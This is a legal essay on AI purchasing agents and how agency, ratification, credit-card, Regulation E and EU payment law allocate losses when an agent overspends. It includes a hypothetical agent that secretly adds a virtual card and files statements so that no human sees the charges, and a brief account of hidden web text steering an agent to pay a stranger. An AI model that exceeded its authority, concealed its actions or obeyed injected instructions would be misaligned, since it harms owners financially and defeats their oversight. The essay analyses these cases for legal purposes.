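A legislature could write a modern necessaries rule for AI agents. Unless the owner had said otherwise, the rule might let an agent with access to household money buy ordinary supplies in ordinary quantities without asking, and pay for urgent work to prevent damage when it could not reach the owner.

There is a reasonable case for this. Most people who hand their shopping to an agent don't want to approve each purchase of dish soap. An agent that placed three small orders a week and asked about each would interrupt its owner 156 times a year. Merchants would also benefit, because they could fill a normal grocery order without wondering whether the agent had permission. An emergency rule would cover events few owners think of when they set up an app, such as a leak where a $400 repair can prevent several thousand dollars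 of water damage.

The German and French codes also suggest that the idea can work. Both let one person bind another for household needs and use broad words such as "appropriately" and "excessive" instead of a fixed sum.

The $260 grocery order is a difficult case for the new rule, however, because the owner did say otherwise by setting a limit of $200 a week. If the rule gave way to that limit, it would add nothing to the agent's authority over this order, but if it overrode the limit, as German law can override a private restriction between spouses, the owner would lose the main means of controlling the agent. A default is useful when the owner has given no instructions, and an owner who sets up a grocery agent has usually given some about groceries.

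Even an owner who set no limit might not need the necessaries rule, because implied authority already covers normal food in normal amounts. A statute that repeated this would mostly help merchants, who can often rely on apparent authority anyway.

The old test was also hard to apply. Groceries at $260 a week cost $13,520 a year, which is 34% of a $40,000 income but only 7% of a $200,000 income, and the grocer doesn't see the household's income. An AI agent connected to its owner's bank account would know more than a Victorian draper did about what the household could afford, but the merchant still wouldn't. The agent might also mistake a large balance for permission to buy expensive things.

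Under the household presumption, merchants bore much of the risk of guessing wrong. Cautious merchants could protect themselves by asking questions, and Haight expected them to keep the questions polite because they wanted to make a sale. That safeguard is weaker online, because a shop's software could ask an agent what is in the fridge, how many people live in the house and how much they earn without embarrassing anybody. The shop could then use the answers for advertising. A rule that rewarded merchants for checking a household's needs would give them an excuse to collect this information.

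The strongest moral reason for the old law is missing for AI agents too. A wife who could not own money or make contracts might go hungry if merchants refused her credit, and the support duty made her husband pay for food he should have provided. No one has a duty to feed or clothe an AI agent. The owner may have a duty to support children in the house, but a merchant's claim for feeding them should depend on their needs, not on whether an AI agent placed the order.

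This objection doesn't defeat the whole proposal, because the household presumption rested instead on the head of the household having left someone in charge of the shopping. Bramwell would have applied it to a housekeeper, who had wages and could make her own contracts. An owner can likewise put an AI agent in charge of purchases. But the presumption was also the rule that a private ban could override, so it supports only a default that yields to the owner's instructions.

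A software agent can also usually ask its principal first. The captain in a foreign port had to decide alone because a letter took weeks. A grocery agent that wants to spend an extra $60 can send a message and wait until the evening. A household that has just received $200 of food can do without the rest for a few hours, so no emergency justifies the $260 order.

The boiler case is different, and a narrow default rule for emergencies would be worth having. It should apply only to an agent that the owner has put in charge of the house, and only after a real attempt to reach the owner and any backup contact. It should also exclude credit, as France does, so that an emergency can't leave the owner with a two-year payment plan. A plumber who sees an actual leak and charges a normal price should be able to keep the money even if the agent's account of its attempts to reach someone turns out to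 be wrong, because the owner chose the agent and can examine its records, which the plumber can't.

The agent should buy only what cannot wait. If the plumber offers to stop the leak for $400 or to install a new boiler for $4,000, the agent may pay for the repair. The owner can decide about the new boiler after landing.

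## Ratification: accepting a purchase after the fact

When the owner's flight lands, a message about the $400 boiler repair is waiting. If they read it and tell the plumber that the agent did the right thing, they have ratified the repair. They owe the $400 as though they had ordered the repair themselves, whether or not the agent had authority.

Ratification matters only when a purchase does not already bind the owner. If the espresso merchant could read the "groceries only, $200 a week" limit on the order and shipped the machine anyway, the owner can send it back or accept it and pay.

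### What ratification requires

The Restatement sets these main conditions in sections 4.01 to 4.08:

1. Someone did the act as the principal's agent, or claimed to.
2. The principal knows the material facts.
3. The principal assents, in words or by conduct that reasonably suggests consent.
4. The principal accepts the whole transaction.
5. The principal does so in time.

The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case about an unlawful text message advertisement. AC Referral had sent it, and the plaintiff argued that five other defendants had ratified it. The court rejected the claim, holding that nobody could ratify the act of someone who was not their agent. Software is not an agent in law either, but this is unlikely to help an owner who keeps the goods. If a court treated the software as a tool, the order would be the owner's own act from the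 start. If it treated the software as analogous to an agent, it would ask whether the software ordered in the owner's name. Even a court that rejected both views could find that the owner had made a new contract by knowingly keeping the goods.

To ratify an act, the principal must make a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve it while knowing everything relevant about it, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so. The Colorado court would not assume this, because nothing the client had signed linked the fund's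 payment to approval of the settlement. By the same reasoning, an owner who accepts a $20 apology credit from an AI agent's provider has not approved the purchase they complained about.

A principal can accept a deal without knowing what it is. In *Fitzmaurice v. Bayley* (1856), a principal wrote that he did not know what his agent had agreed to but must support him in all he had done. An English court held that this ratified the deal. An owner who tells a shop "whatever my agent ordered is fine" likewise risks being bound by an order they haven't seen.

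Under the rule against partial ratification, an owner can't accept only the favorable parts of a contract. Suppose the agent signs the household up for the meal kit at $45 a week, with half-price boxes for the first month and a 26-week minimum. The owner can't keep the discount and reject the minimum term unless the seller agrees. But an owner who eats the food in the first box without knowing about the minimum term has not ratified the contract, because the term is a material fact.

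Ratification also makes the principal responsible for how the agent got the deal. If the agent got a student discount by falsely stating that the principal was a student, a principal who knowingly accepts the purchase takes on the legal consequences of that statement.

### Bound from the date of purchase

Ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal, so it can bind someone who tried to withdraw in the meantime. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, a 1941 article in the Canadian Bar Review, gives the dates in the leading case, *Bolton Partners v. Lambert* (1889). On December 8, 1886, Lambert offered to take a lease of a company's property. On December 14, Scratchley, one of the company's directors, accepted in its name but without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer on January 13, and the board confirmed Scratchley's acceptance on January 23. The English Court of Appeal held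 that Lambert had to take the lease because the board's decision took effect from December 14, before he withdrew.

Several judges disliked the result. Lord Justice Fry complained that a person in Lambert's position had neither a contract nor the right to withdraw an offer. Justice North followed the decision soon afterwards but protested that an offer to an unauthorized agent was now harder to withdraw than one made directly to the principal. In 1925, Justice Isaacs, dissenting in the High Court of Australia, said *Bolton* was not good law.

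American courts generally let the other side withdraw before ratification, and the Restatement adopts that rule in section 4.05. This seems fairer than binding a merchant who is still waiting, because the principal can choose whether and when to ratify.

English courts have limited *Bolton* in several ways. The principal must ratify within a reasonable time, and the agent and the other party can agree to cancel the deal before then. If the agent accepts "subject to" the principal's approval, the other party can withdraw until that approval comes. A court applied this limit in 1931 to a property sale that most of a charity's board had accepted subject to a later meeting. An AI agent could mark an over-limit order "subject to approval", so the merchant would know not to pack the goods yet.

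### When the agent names no principal

In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901), the House of Lords held that a principal cannot ratify a contract if the agent never revealed having a principal. According to *Story Case*, a corn merchant named Roberts had permission to buy wheat for himself and the Keighley firm jointly, at a set price and no later than May 11. Two days after the deadline, he bought wheat from Durant at a higher price, in his own name. The firm approved the purchase the next day. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) explains that the price then fell and the buyers backed out. Durant resold the wheat at a loss and sued the firm.

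The Lords ruled unanimously for the firm. Roberts had meant to buy partly for the firm, but they held that an intention he had kept to himself could not create a contract. Lord Brampton warned that merchants would otherwise need "the doubtful science of thought-reading".

Rochvarg points out that lawyers use the case to deny hidden principals the right to ratify, although the rule let the hidden principal in that case escape a debt. Rochvarg would let hidden principals ratify contracts, since they can already enforce the ones they authorized in advance. The American Law Institute took that position in section 4.03 of its 2006 Restatement, while England and South Africa keep the older rule.

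Most AI shopping agents check out in their owner's name, so *Keighley* rarely matters. It could matter if a provider buys goods in its own name and passes them on. Suppose a provider's agent orders a $700 desk in the provider's name for a user whose limit was $500. The user approves, and the seller then refuses to deliver. The user could enforce the order under the American rule, but under English law would have to rely on the provider to do it.

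### A fur coat and some dress material

People often accept a purchase without saying so directly. In *Jordan Marsh Co. v. Hedtler* (1921), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, Hedtler's wife had charged a $200 fur coat to him. When he heard about it, he wrote telling the store "not to give any further credit to my wife", but he did not deny that he owed the money. He later had the marriage annulled because she already had a husband.

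Without a valid marriage, Hedtler had no duty to support her, so the store had to rely on agency. The court held that a jury could find that he had ratified the purchase, but it didn't decide whether he had. The letter on its own is weak evidence of ratification, because a person can forbid future purchases without accepting a past one. An owner who wants to reject an AI agent's order should tell the shop that they didn't authorize the order and are returning it, and that the shop should accept no more orders from the agent.

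The husband in an earlier case, *Conrad v. Abbott* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1882), went further. When a merchant showed him the bill for his wife's purchases, he promised to pay it, told the merchant not to sell her anything more on his credit, and asked the merchant not to tell her. The court held that such a promise would ratify the past purchases even though he had refused to pay for future ones.

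Keeping the goods from an unauthorised purchase can bind the principal as much as a promise would. In *Waithman v Wakefield* (1807), Mrs Wakefield ordered dress material on her husband's account without any authority. The unpaid sellers visited the couple and asked for the material back. Mr Wakefield disowned the purchase and agreed to return it, but his wife refused and he gave way. He had to pay because he had control of the goods and did not return them.

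In *Cornwall v. Wilson* (1750), a principal objected that his agent had bought hemp above the price limit, but he then disposed of some of it as if it were his own, so he had to pay for all of it. An owner who complains about the $260 grocery order and then cooks the food is in much the same position.

### Unread notifications

An owner can ratify a purchase only if they know about it. Leaving a notification unread for a week is not enough, even though the owner could have read it, but card and bank law can be harsher on customers who don't read their statements. A court also should not treat the owner as knowing everything the AI agent has on record, because the agent always has a record of what it bought and the knowledge requirement would then protect nobody.

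A notification the owner has read helps only if it contains the material facts. The owner can decide whether to accept the purchase after reading "Espresso machine, $900, outside your grocery limit," but not after reading "Your order is on its way," which leaves out the item and the price.

Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* warns that some owners may approve purchases without checking them. If they were given an accurate summary and chose not to read it, a court would probably hold them to the purchase, since they took the same risk as the principal in *Fitzmaurice*. If the summary left out a 26-week minimum term, the approval should not cover that term.

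Owners can also lose the right to deny that they ratified. Suppose the espresso merchant asks whether the owner is keeping the machine, and the owner replies "all good" without reading the question properly. The merchant then turns down an offer for the machine from another buyer. Under section 4.08, the owner may be held to the purchase because the merchant reasonably relied on the reply.

### Ten days with the espresso machine

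If the machine arrives while the owner is abroad and sits in its box for ten days, the owner has not accepted it, because they don't know it is there. If the owner has read the message and makes coffee with the machine every morning, they have treated it as theirs and owe $900. The case is harder if the owner knows about the machine, leaves it in the box and says nothing.

DeMott explains that courts may infer consent from a principal's silence if past dealings gave the merchant reason to expect an objection, and also from the principal keeping a benefit. South African law protects the principal more, binding them only if their conduct has no reasonable explanation other than an intention to ratify. Ten days of silence would probably fail that test. An American court might consider the shop's returns policy, since an owner ten days into a thirty-day return period may still be deciding. If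 the shop has asked twice for the machine back, the silence looks much more like a decision to keep it.

Keeping a benefit is evidence of consent only if the owner could have given it back. Nobody can return a boiler repair, so an owner doesn't ratify one by coming home and turning on the heating. A family that finished the $260 of groceries before anyone saw the bill did not knowingly accept the price, though the grocer might still claim the value of the food.

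Sometimes an owner accepts a purchase only to limit a loss. Suppose the merchant has charged the card and won't take the machine back, so the owner sells it for $500. The merchant could argue that selling it was ratification. If the agent were human, the owner could still claim the $400 loss from the agent, because under section 4.02 a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss does not release the agent. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent.

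### When the agent accepts the delivery

An AI agent that orders goods may also answer the merchant's questions. If the espresso merchant writes, "This order is above your limit. Do you want to keep it?" and the agent replies yes, that reply does not ratify the purchase. The consent must come from the owner, and the agent had no more authority to accept a $900 machine than to order one. Otherwise an agent could make any purchase over its limit binding by sending a second message.

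Someone else can ratify a purchase for the principal, but only with authority to do so. A company's board can approve a deal that one of its directors had no power to make. A household could authorize a second AI agent to review and approve grocery orders of up to $300, and its approval of the $260 order would bind the owner. The second agent is a poor safeguard if both agents run on the same model and read the same order history, since it may repeat the first one's mistake.

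An owner who tells a shop to send every question about orders to the agent may also give the agent apparent authority to accept deliveries. The espresso merchant would struggle to make that argument, because it had read the limit.

### Approving one order without raising the limit

The weekly limit stays at $200 even if the owner approves the $260 grocery order. This rule comes from *Irvine v. Union Bank of Australia* (1877), in which the Privy Council, the court that heard appeals from Britain's colonies, held that ratifying an act gives the agent no new authority. The husband in *Conrad v. Abbott* could therefore pay one bill and refuse the next.

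Repeated approval, however, may give an agent authority for similar purchases in the future. The Restatement's commentary treats a principal's knowledge of similar acts, and failure to object to them, as relevant to what an agent could reasonably believe. Suppose the owner approves orders of $255, $270 and $260 in successive weeks without complaint. A careful assistant might conclude that $200 was only a rough target. The agent may then have implied authority for another order of about $260, but it would have none for an order of $400.

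Software can exaggerate this effect if it stores each approval as a new limit. If an agent asks for 30% more each time, four approvals would raise a $200 limit to about $571, though the owner might remember agreeing only to a few larger orders. An approval screen should therefore make the owner choose between "this order only" and "raise my limit".

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment system from their company, ChainIT, that records an agent's standing authority separately from a person's approval of a payment. The system ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of one exact payment. Changing the payee or the amount changes the fingerprint, so the approval no longer applies. The credential that releases the payment works only once.

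### Undoing an error under UETA

Section 10 of UETA can help an owner undo a purchase that would otherwise bind them if the merchant's automated system gave no chance to correct a mistake. On learning of the mistake, the owner must promptly tell the merchant that they did not mean to be bound. They must also return the goods, or destroy them if told to, and must not have used or benefited from them, so even a single use could end the right to undo the purchase. Merchants can't exclude this right in their terms, but they can prevent it from arising by adding a confirmation screen.

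Proskauer suggests that section 10 may be relevant when an AI tool misunderstands a prompt or makes something up. But the section's right to undo covers only a human's own error in dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's order form. Buying the espresso machine was a mistake by the owner's own software, and the drafters left such system errors to other rules.

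One of those rules could help when two parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If one party skips the procedure, the party who followed it may avoid the effect of an error that it would have caught. Vermont has adopted this rule in its General Assembly's *Effect of change or error*. The drafters give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose computer system changes the number to 1,000.

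Suppose an owner and a grocer agree that the grocer will text the owner before filling any order above $200. The owner asks for one case of water, the agent orders forty, and the grocer ships them without texting. Section 10 probably lets the owner undo the order. It less clearly covers an order for an espresso machine nobody asked for, because it deals with errors in transmission, and the agent may have sent exactly the order it had decided to place.

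### Waiting to see how the deal turns out

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait and see whether the deal turns out well. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its limit by ordering a $600 graphics card, and the merchant can't withdraw. Over the next month, the price is equally likely to rise to $750 or fall to $450. The principal ratifies if it rises, gaining $150, and refuses if it falls, for an average gain of $75. The merchant is $75 worse off on average than if the agent had never placed the order, because half the time it must sell a $750 card for $600, and it gets nothing for taking that risk.

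Something similar happened in 1898, when a man named Vilmar sold 3,000 quarters of wheat in a principal's name, secretly meaning to keep the profit. The market fell, and the buyers, who had begun to suspect Vilmar, refused to go ahead. The principal then ratified the sale, and an English court, following *Bolton*, held the buyers to the old price. English law even lets the owner of insured goods ratify a policy after learning that the goods are lost.

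AI agents could make this more profitable, since software can place many orders and watch every price. An owner who set a low limit and let the agent exceed it on a hundred such graphics cards would gain $7,500 on average by keeping only the cards that rose in price. Merchants have some protection, because apparent authority will often bind the owner at once if the merchant never saw the limit. A merchant who did see it can refuse the order, and one who ships anyway takes the risk that the owner will reject the purchase.

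### Silence and return windows

A deadline shortens the wait, but the law or the software then needs a rule for what silence means. In Germany, the merchant can demand an answer, and two weeks' silence counts as refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated a failure to answer in time as ratification. A later version reversed that rule.

The better default for the owner depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose the agent reports 100 over-limit orders, the owner would want 90 of them, and the owner misses one message in five. Two of the ten unwanted orders go through if silence means approval, while 18 of the 90 wanted orders fail if it means refusal. Approval is then the better default as long as an unwanted purchase is less than nine times as bad for the owner as losing a wanted one. That may well be true of groceries, but probably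 not of a $900 machine that the owner can't return. If the owner wanted only half of the orders, each default would produce ten mistakes, and refusal would be better whenever an unwanted purchase was worse than losing a wanted one.

Merchants and providers that earn a fee on each sale gain most when silence means approval, so those providers have little reason to make their notices easy to see. Owners who are ill, travelling or receiving too many messages lose out. Because silence alone is not normally assent, the owner would have to agree to this arrangement beforehand. The agent then has actual authority, subject to a condition. For example, it may spend up to $300 unless the owner objects within a day.

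Treating silence as refusal protects people who miss messages. It also means an owner waiting for a better price must decide by the deadline. The merchant has to hold the goods until then, so the deadline should suit the purchase. Two weeks is much too long for fresh fish or the last seat on a flight.

A return window lets the merchant ship immediately and the owner decide with the goods in hand. The owner doesn't have to prove that the agent exceeded its instructions, and nobody has to argue about whether leaving the machine in its box for ten days amounts to consent. The merchant pays for handling and unsold stock, and will probably pass some of that cost on to other customers. The owner can still take advantage of the delay, for example by returning the $900 machine on the twenty-fifth day because another shop has cut its price to $700. But the merchant chose to offer the window and could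 set its prices to cover that risk.

A return window doesn't help with meals already eaten or repairs already done, and sending back the first box of a meal kit doesn't necessarily cancel the other twenty-five. For long contracts, an owner's silence should count as refusal, so that an owner who never saw the message isn't still paying for the kit six months later.

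## Card and bank law: who bears a payment the customer did not want

An owner who can't return the espresso machine may ask the bank for the money instead. Agency law decides whether the owner owes the merchant $900, but payment law decides whether the bank may take that money from the owner, and the results can differ. If a card issuer refunds the owner, it usually recovers the money from the merchant through the card network, but the merchant can still sue the owner for the price.

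A payment is unauthorized when card or bank law treats it as made without the customer's authority, in which case someone else bears most of the loss. American law defines the term differently for credit cards and bank accounts.

### Credit cards in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. A use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If a thief uses the card to send groceries to the cardholder's house and the family knowingly eats them, the cardholder has benefited and loses the protection.

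The issuer has to prove either that the use was authorized or that it met the conditions for charging the $50. One condition is that the issuer gave merchants a way to identify the user, such as a signature or photograph. The official commentary to Regulation Z, which implements the act, does not count a card number typed into a website as identification. A cardholder therefore owes the full amount of an online purchase if the user had authority to make it, and normally owes nothing if the user did not.

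Courts have mostly ruled against cardholders who voluntarily gave someone else their card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. Martin said he had also written to American Express asking it to keep the account's total below $1,000. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held Martin liable for the charges because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card, and the associate still had at least apparent authority after exceeding the limit. The judges worried that a dishonest cardholder could otherwise let friends charge hundreds of dollars and then pay only $50.

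Limiting the purpose of a card did not protect the cardholder either. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a fuel card to the chief pilot of the firm that ran its jet. He was allowed to buy fuel only for the company's own flights, but he also charged about $89,000 for charter flights. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because fuel sellers could not know which flights the card was for. An owner who stores a credit card with an AI agent for groceries and finds a charge for an espresso machine is in much the same position.

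In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), two wives had asked the bank to give their husbands cards on the wives' accounts. Each later told the bank that she would no longer pay for her husband's charges, but the husbands kept using the cards, which carried their own names. Utah's Supreme Court held the wives liable for more than $50 because the husbands still looked authorized to any merchant who saw the cards. Justice Durham's dissent is more persuasive, because the bank was the one demanding payment and it knew the wives had refused to cover further charges. Similarly, a draper who had read a husband's newspaper notice that he would not pay his wife's debts could not have claimed to rely on her apparent authority.

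The commentary to Regulation Z now gives notice more weight. If a cardholder lets a relative or co-worker use a card and that person exceeds the permission given, the cardholder is liable unless they have told the issuer that the person may no longer use it. This would have helped the wives in *Walker Bank* but not Martin, who told the issuer about a limit but let the associate keep the card.

### Statements nobody read

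Cardholders can also become liable for charges made by someone they never authorized. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the personal assistant of Edward Minskoff, a New York property developer, obtained cards on his and his company's accounts without permission. She charged hundreds of thousands of dollars and paid the bills with forged checks. Minskoff did not notice because she handled the mail and the statements as part of her job.

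The appeals court held that obtaining a card by fraud gives the thief no apparent authority, so the early charges were unauthorized. It also held that a cardholder who fails to examine the statements after a reasonable chance to do so creates apparent authority for the charges that follow. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled more narrowly in *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004). It relied on the company's repeated payment of an employee's charges without protest, and declined to hold that failing to read a statement was enough by itself.

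The facts of *Minskoff* could easily recur with an AI agent. Suppose an owner lets an agent manage email and pay the monthly bills, and the agent adds a second virtual card to the account without asking. The statement shows the new card, but the agent files the statement and pays it. No human has seen the charges, yet the owner could still owe for all but the earliest. An owner should have card alerts sent to a phone number or address the agent doesn't manage.

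### When the cardholder refuses the goods

Regulation Z also lets a credit cardholder dispute a charge, whether or not it was authorized, for goods that the cardholder did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and need not pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

The law firm Goodwin thinks this right will be important for agents' purchases. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* warns merchants that customers who merely dislike what an agent chose will be tempted to call the problem a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the issuer agrees, it credits the customer, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Merchants with many such disputes also risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. A customer may instead argue that the agent exceeded its authority.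 Goodwin points out that large merchants can shift that risk by contract to the company running the agent, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

The right doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted, and state law determines whether the customer accepted them. An owner who leaves the coffee machine in its box and tells the shop to collect it has an arguable dispute, but an owner who has used it for a month does not.

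### Debit cards and bank transfers

Congress passed a separate law for bank accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, in 1978. Regulation E, which implements it, covers debit cards and most electronic payments from a consumer's account. On its face, it protects the customer more than credit-card law does. A transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it lacked *actual* authority and the customer got no benefit, even if the merchant reasonably believed that person had authority.

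An exception removes most of this protection. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it a means of access, such as a card or password, unless the customer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official commentary adds that if the person "exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers". *AI in banking*, by Backbase, a company that sells software to banks, gives the example of a customer who hands a friend a card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the customer cannot ask the bank to cover the loss.

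The notice in Regulation E resembles a master's warning to a tradesman not to trust his servant, but one message to the bank frees the customer from liability for every later payment, whereas a master or husband had to warn each shop. A master could, however, give a tradesman a limited instruction, such as "meat only", and a tradesman who knew of the limit could not rely on apparent authority to exceed it. The test in Regulation E is whether the customer has said that the person's transfers are no longer authorized, and telling the bank "my agent may spend only $200 a week" doesn't clearly meet it. The customer may have to dismiss the agent to get any protection, so a spending limit is useful mainly if the bank or the card enforces it.

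Banks' contracts sometimes require more than notice. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats transactions by a delegate, a person the customer has appointed to use the account, as authorized until the bank has been told otherwise and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. This applies only where no law or regulation provides differently. Regulation E has no such grace period, so a consumer whose delegate takes $500 one hour after the bank gets the notice has a good case for a refund.

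The customer's share of an unauthorized transfer depends on how quickly they report it. If a thief has stolen a card or password, the customer bears at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they tell it later. Suppose the thief takes $100 during those two days and another $600 before the customer calls. The customer would bear $50 of the first sum and all of the second, but the limit reduces that $650 to $500.

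A customer who does not read bank statements can lose much more. The customer has 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorized transfer shown on it. If the customer misses that deadline, there is no cap on their liability for later losses that the bank can show a timely report would have prevented. Under the commentary, negligence does not otherwise increase the customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

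Regulation E doesn't give debit-card customers the right that credit-card customers have to dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept. A debit-card customer with an authorized but unwanted purchase has to rely on the shop, the card network's rules or any protection the bank or provider offers voluntarily. The money has already left the account, whereas a credit-card customer can withhold payment during the dispute.

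Business accounts get even less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders. Goodwin explains that if the bank and the business agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound even by an order that nobody authorized.

### Whether software is a "person" given access

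Regulation E's exception applies to a "person" whom the customer gave access to the account. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, which leaves out software. A customer might therefore argue that the exception can't apply to an AI agent, and that the bank must refund the espresso machine.

The argument fails because it treats the software as a person in one part of the same definition but not in the other. A transfer is unauthorized only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the software is not a person, the transfer doesn't meet that test, and the natural conclusion is that the customer initiated it, using the software as a tool.

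The result is the same if the customer stored a card with the agent's provider. A company like Meta is an organization and so counts as a person. The provider is therefore the person who was given access, and if the agent overspends, the provider has exceeded its authority. The customer is still fully liable until the bank gets notice. Goodwin regards it as largely settled between customers and banks that whoever hands over credentials is liable for the resulting payments, whether a human or an AI system received them.

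The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or password from the customer by fraud, so the exception for people the customer gave access to doesn't cover a fake shopping app that exists to collect card numbers. It also doesn't cover a thief who steals credentials from an honest provider, because the customer never gave the thief access.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose hidden text on a web page causes an honest agent to send $300 from its owner's bank account to a stranger. If the stranger initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent, it was unauthorized. If the agent was deceived into initiating it, the transfer looks more like a payment a customer makes after a scammer's phone call, which American banks generally treat as authorized. The stranger's intention is the same under both readings. The customer would do better to argue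 the first, especially if the hidden text specified the amount and destination and the agent merely followed it.

### Consent and authentication in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The consent can cover one payment or a series. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, but this cap does not apply if the customer was grossly negligent with the card or its security codes.

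The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with their phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the approval is tied to a specific amount and payee. An agent that tried to buy a €900 espresso machine with its owner's card would normally trigger a prompt on the owner's phone showing the price and the shop. If a bank doesn't ask for strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

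This protects owners well from surprises, but it doesn't fit agents that buy without asking. There are exceptions for small payments, for payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for some fixed recurring payments. A merchant can also charge a stored card without a new prompt if the customer agreed to this earlier. Unusually, the customer has a right to a refund of such a payment even though it was authorized, if the agreement did not state the exact amount and the payment exceeded what the customer could reasonably have expected, given past spending and the circumstances. The customer has eight weeks to ask for the refund.

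That test would suit the $260 grocery order, at least if the supermarket charged a stored card. A household that had spent between €140 and €195 on each of forty orders could argue that €260 was more than it expected. The bank could reply that grocery bills vary and that €260 is ordinary for a week. The amount seems borderline, but the customer can at least argue about expectations, which Regulation E does not allow.

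The directive provides for licensed payment initiation services, which can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's explicit consent. The bank can refuse a service access only for justified reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized payments. The service must hold insurance or a similar guarantee. If a payment is unauthorized, the customer's bank refunds the customer, and the service must compensate the bank if it was responsible. A provider of AI agents in Europe could seek such a license. It would then have insurance or a guarantee to cover compensation it owed, and the customer would not have to share a password with an unlicensed company.

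The United Kingdom wrote nearly the same rules into its Payment Services Regulations 2017, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects a customer from losses caused by someone who is not the customer's agent and whom the law does not treat as one. A dispute over an AI agent's use of a British credit card could therefore depend on agency law.

The EU and Britain are both revising their rules. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state after a transition period. Until then, the 2015 directive governs payments. The European Commission's 2023 draft of the regulation replaced the word "consent" with "permission" but kept the rule that a payment without it is unauthorized. In Britain, the Treasury announced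 in November 2024 that it would move the detailed authentication rules into the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, where the regulator could adapt them more easily.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can also cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, which resolves many of these disputes without a bank. This right covers the espresso machine, but not fresh food or an urgent repair that the customer asked for.

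### Children with a parent's tablet

Between 2011 and 2013, children playing games on phones and tablets used their parents' stored cards to buy virtual goods that the parents had not agreed to. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over these purchases in 2014.

The cases concerned how each company obtained approval. After a parent typed a password on an Apple device, Apple stored it for 15 minutes, and a child could make any number of purchases in that time. Apple did not tell parents about this. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Google's window lasted 30 minutes. Amazon at first required no password for purchases inside apps, then required one only for single charges above $20, so a child could still make many smaller purchases without one.

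Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon fought the case, and in 2016 a federal judge in Seattle found it liable. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds after the parties dropped their appeals in 2017.

The FTC relied on the ban on unfair business practices, without asking whether the parents had given their children apparent authority. A parent who handed over an unlocked tablet with a stored card might well have lost on that question under the reasoning of *Martin*. The ban applies when a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency required the companies to get the account holder's express, informed consent to each charge, unless that person had knowingly agreed to future charges. In the Amazon case, the court rejected the argument that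 refunds cured the problem, partly because parents had to spend time finding the charges and asking for their money.

Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented from the Apple settlement, arguing that only a tiny share of users had complained and that the 15-minute window saved everyone else from typing a password repeatedly. An AI agent raises the same trade-off between convenience and control, with more money at stake.

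The cases are in one respect a better precedent for AI agents than *Martin*, because they put the duty on the company that designed the checkout and could fix it for millions of households at once. But they help only an owner who was not properly told what the agent could do. An owner who turns off purchase approvals after a clear warning has given informed consent to purchases made without asking, while one who approves a single purchase and then discovers that the provider kept the card available for a week has a complaint much like the parents'.

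### Banks turn outside agents away

Banks faced the same problem in the autumn of 2026, after the launch of Muse. Panelists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had designed their defenses for humans and now had to deal with software using a customer's own credentials. A bank can't tell from a correct password who entered it.

According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said within a week in October that outside AI agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still allow authorized connections that can read a balance but not make a payment.

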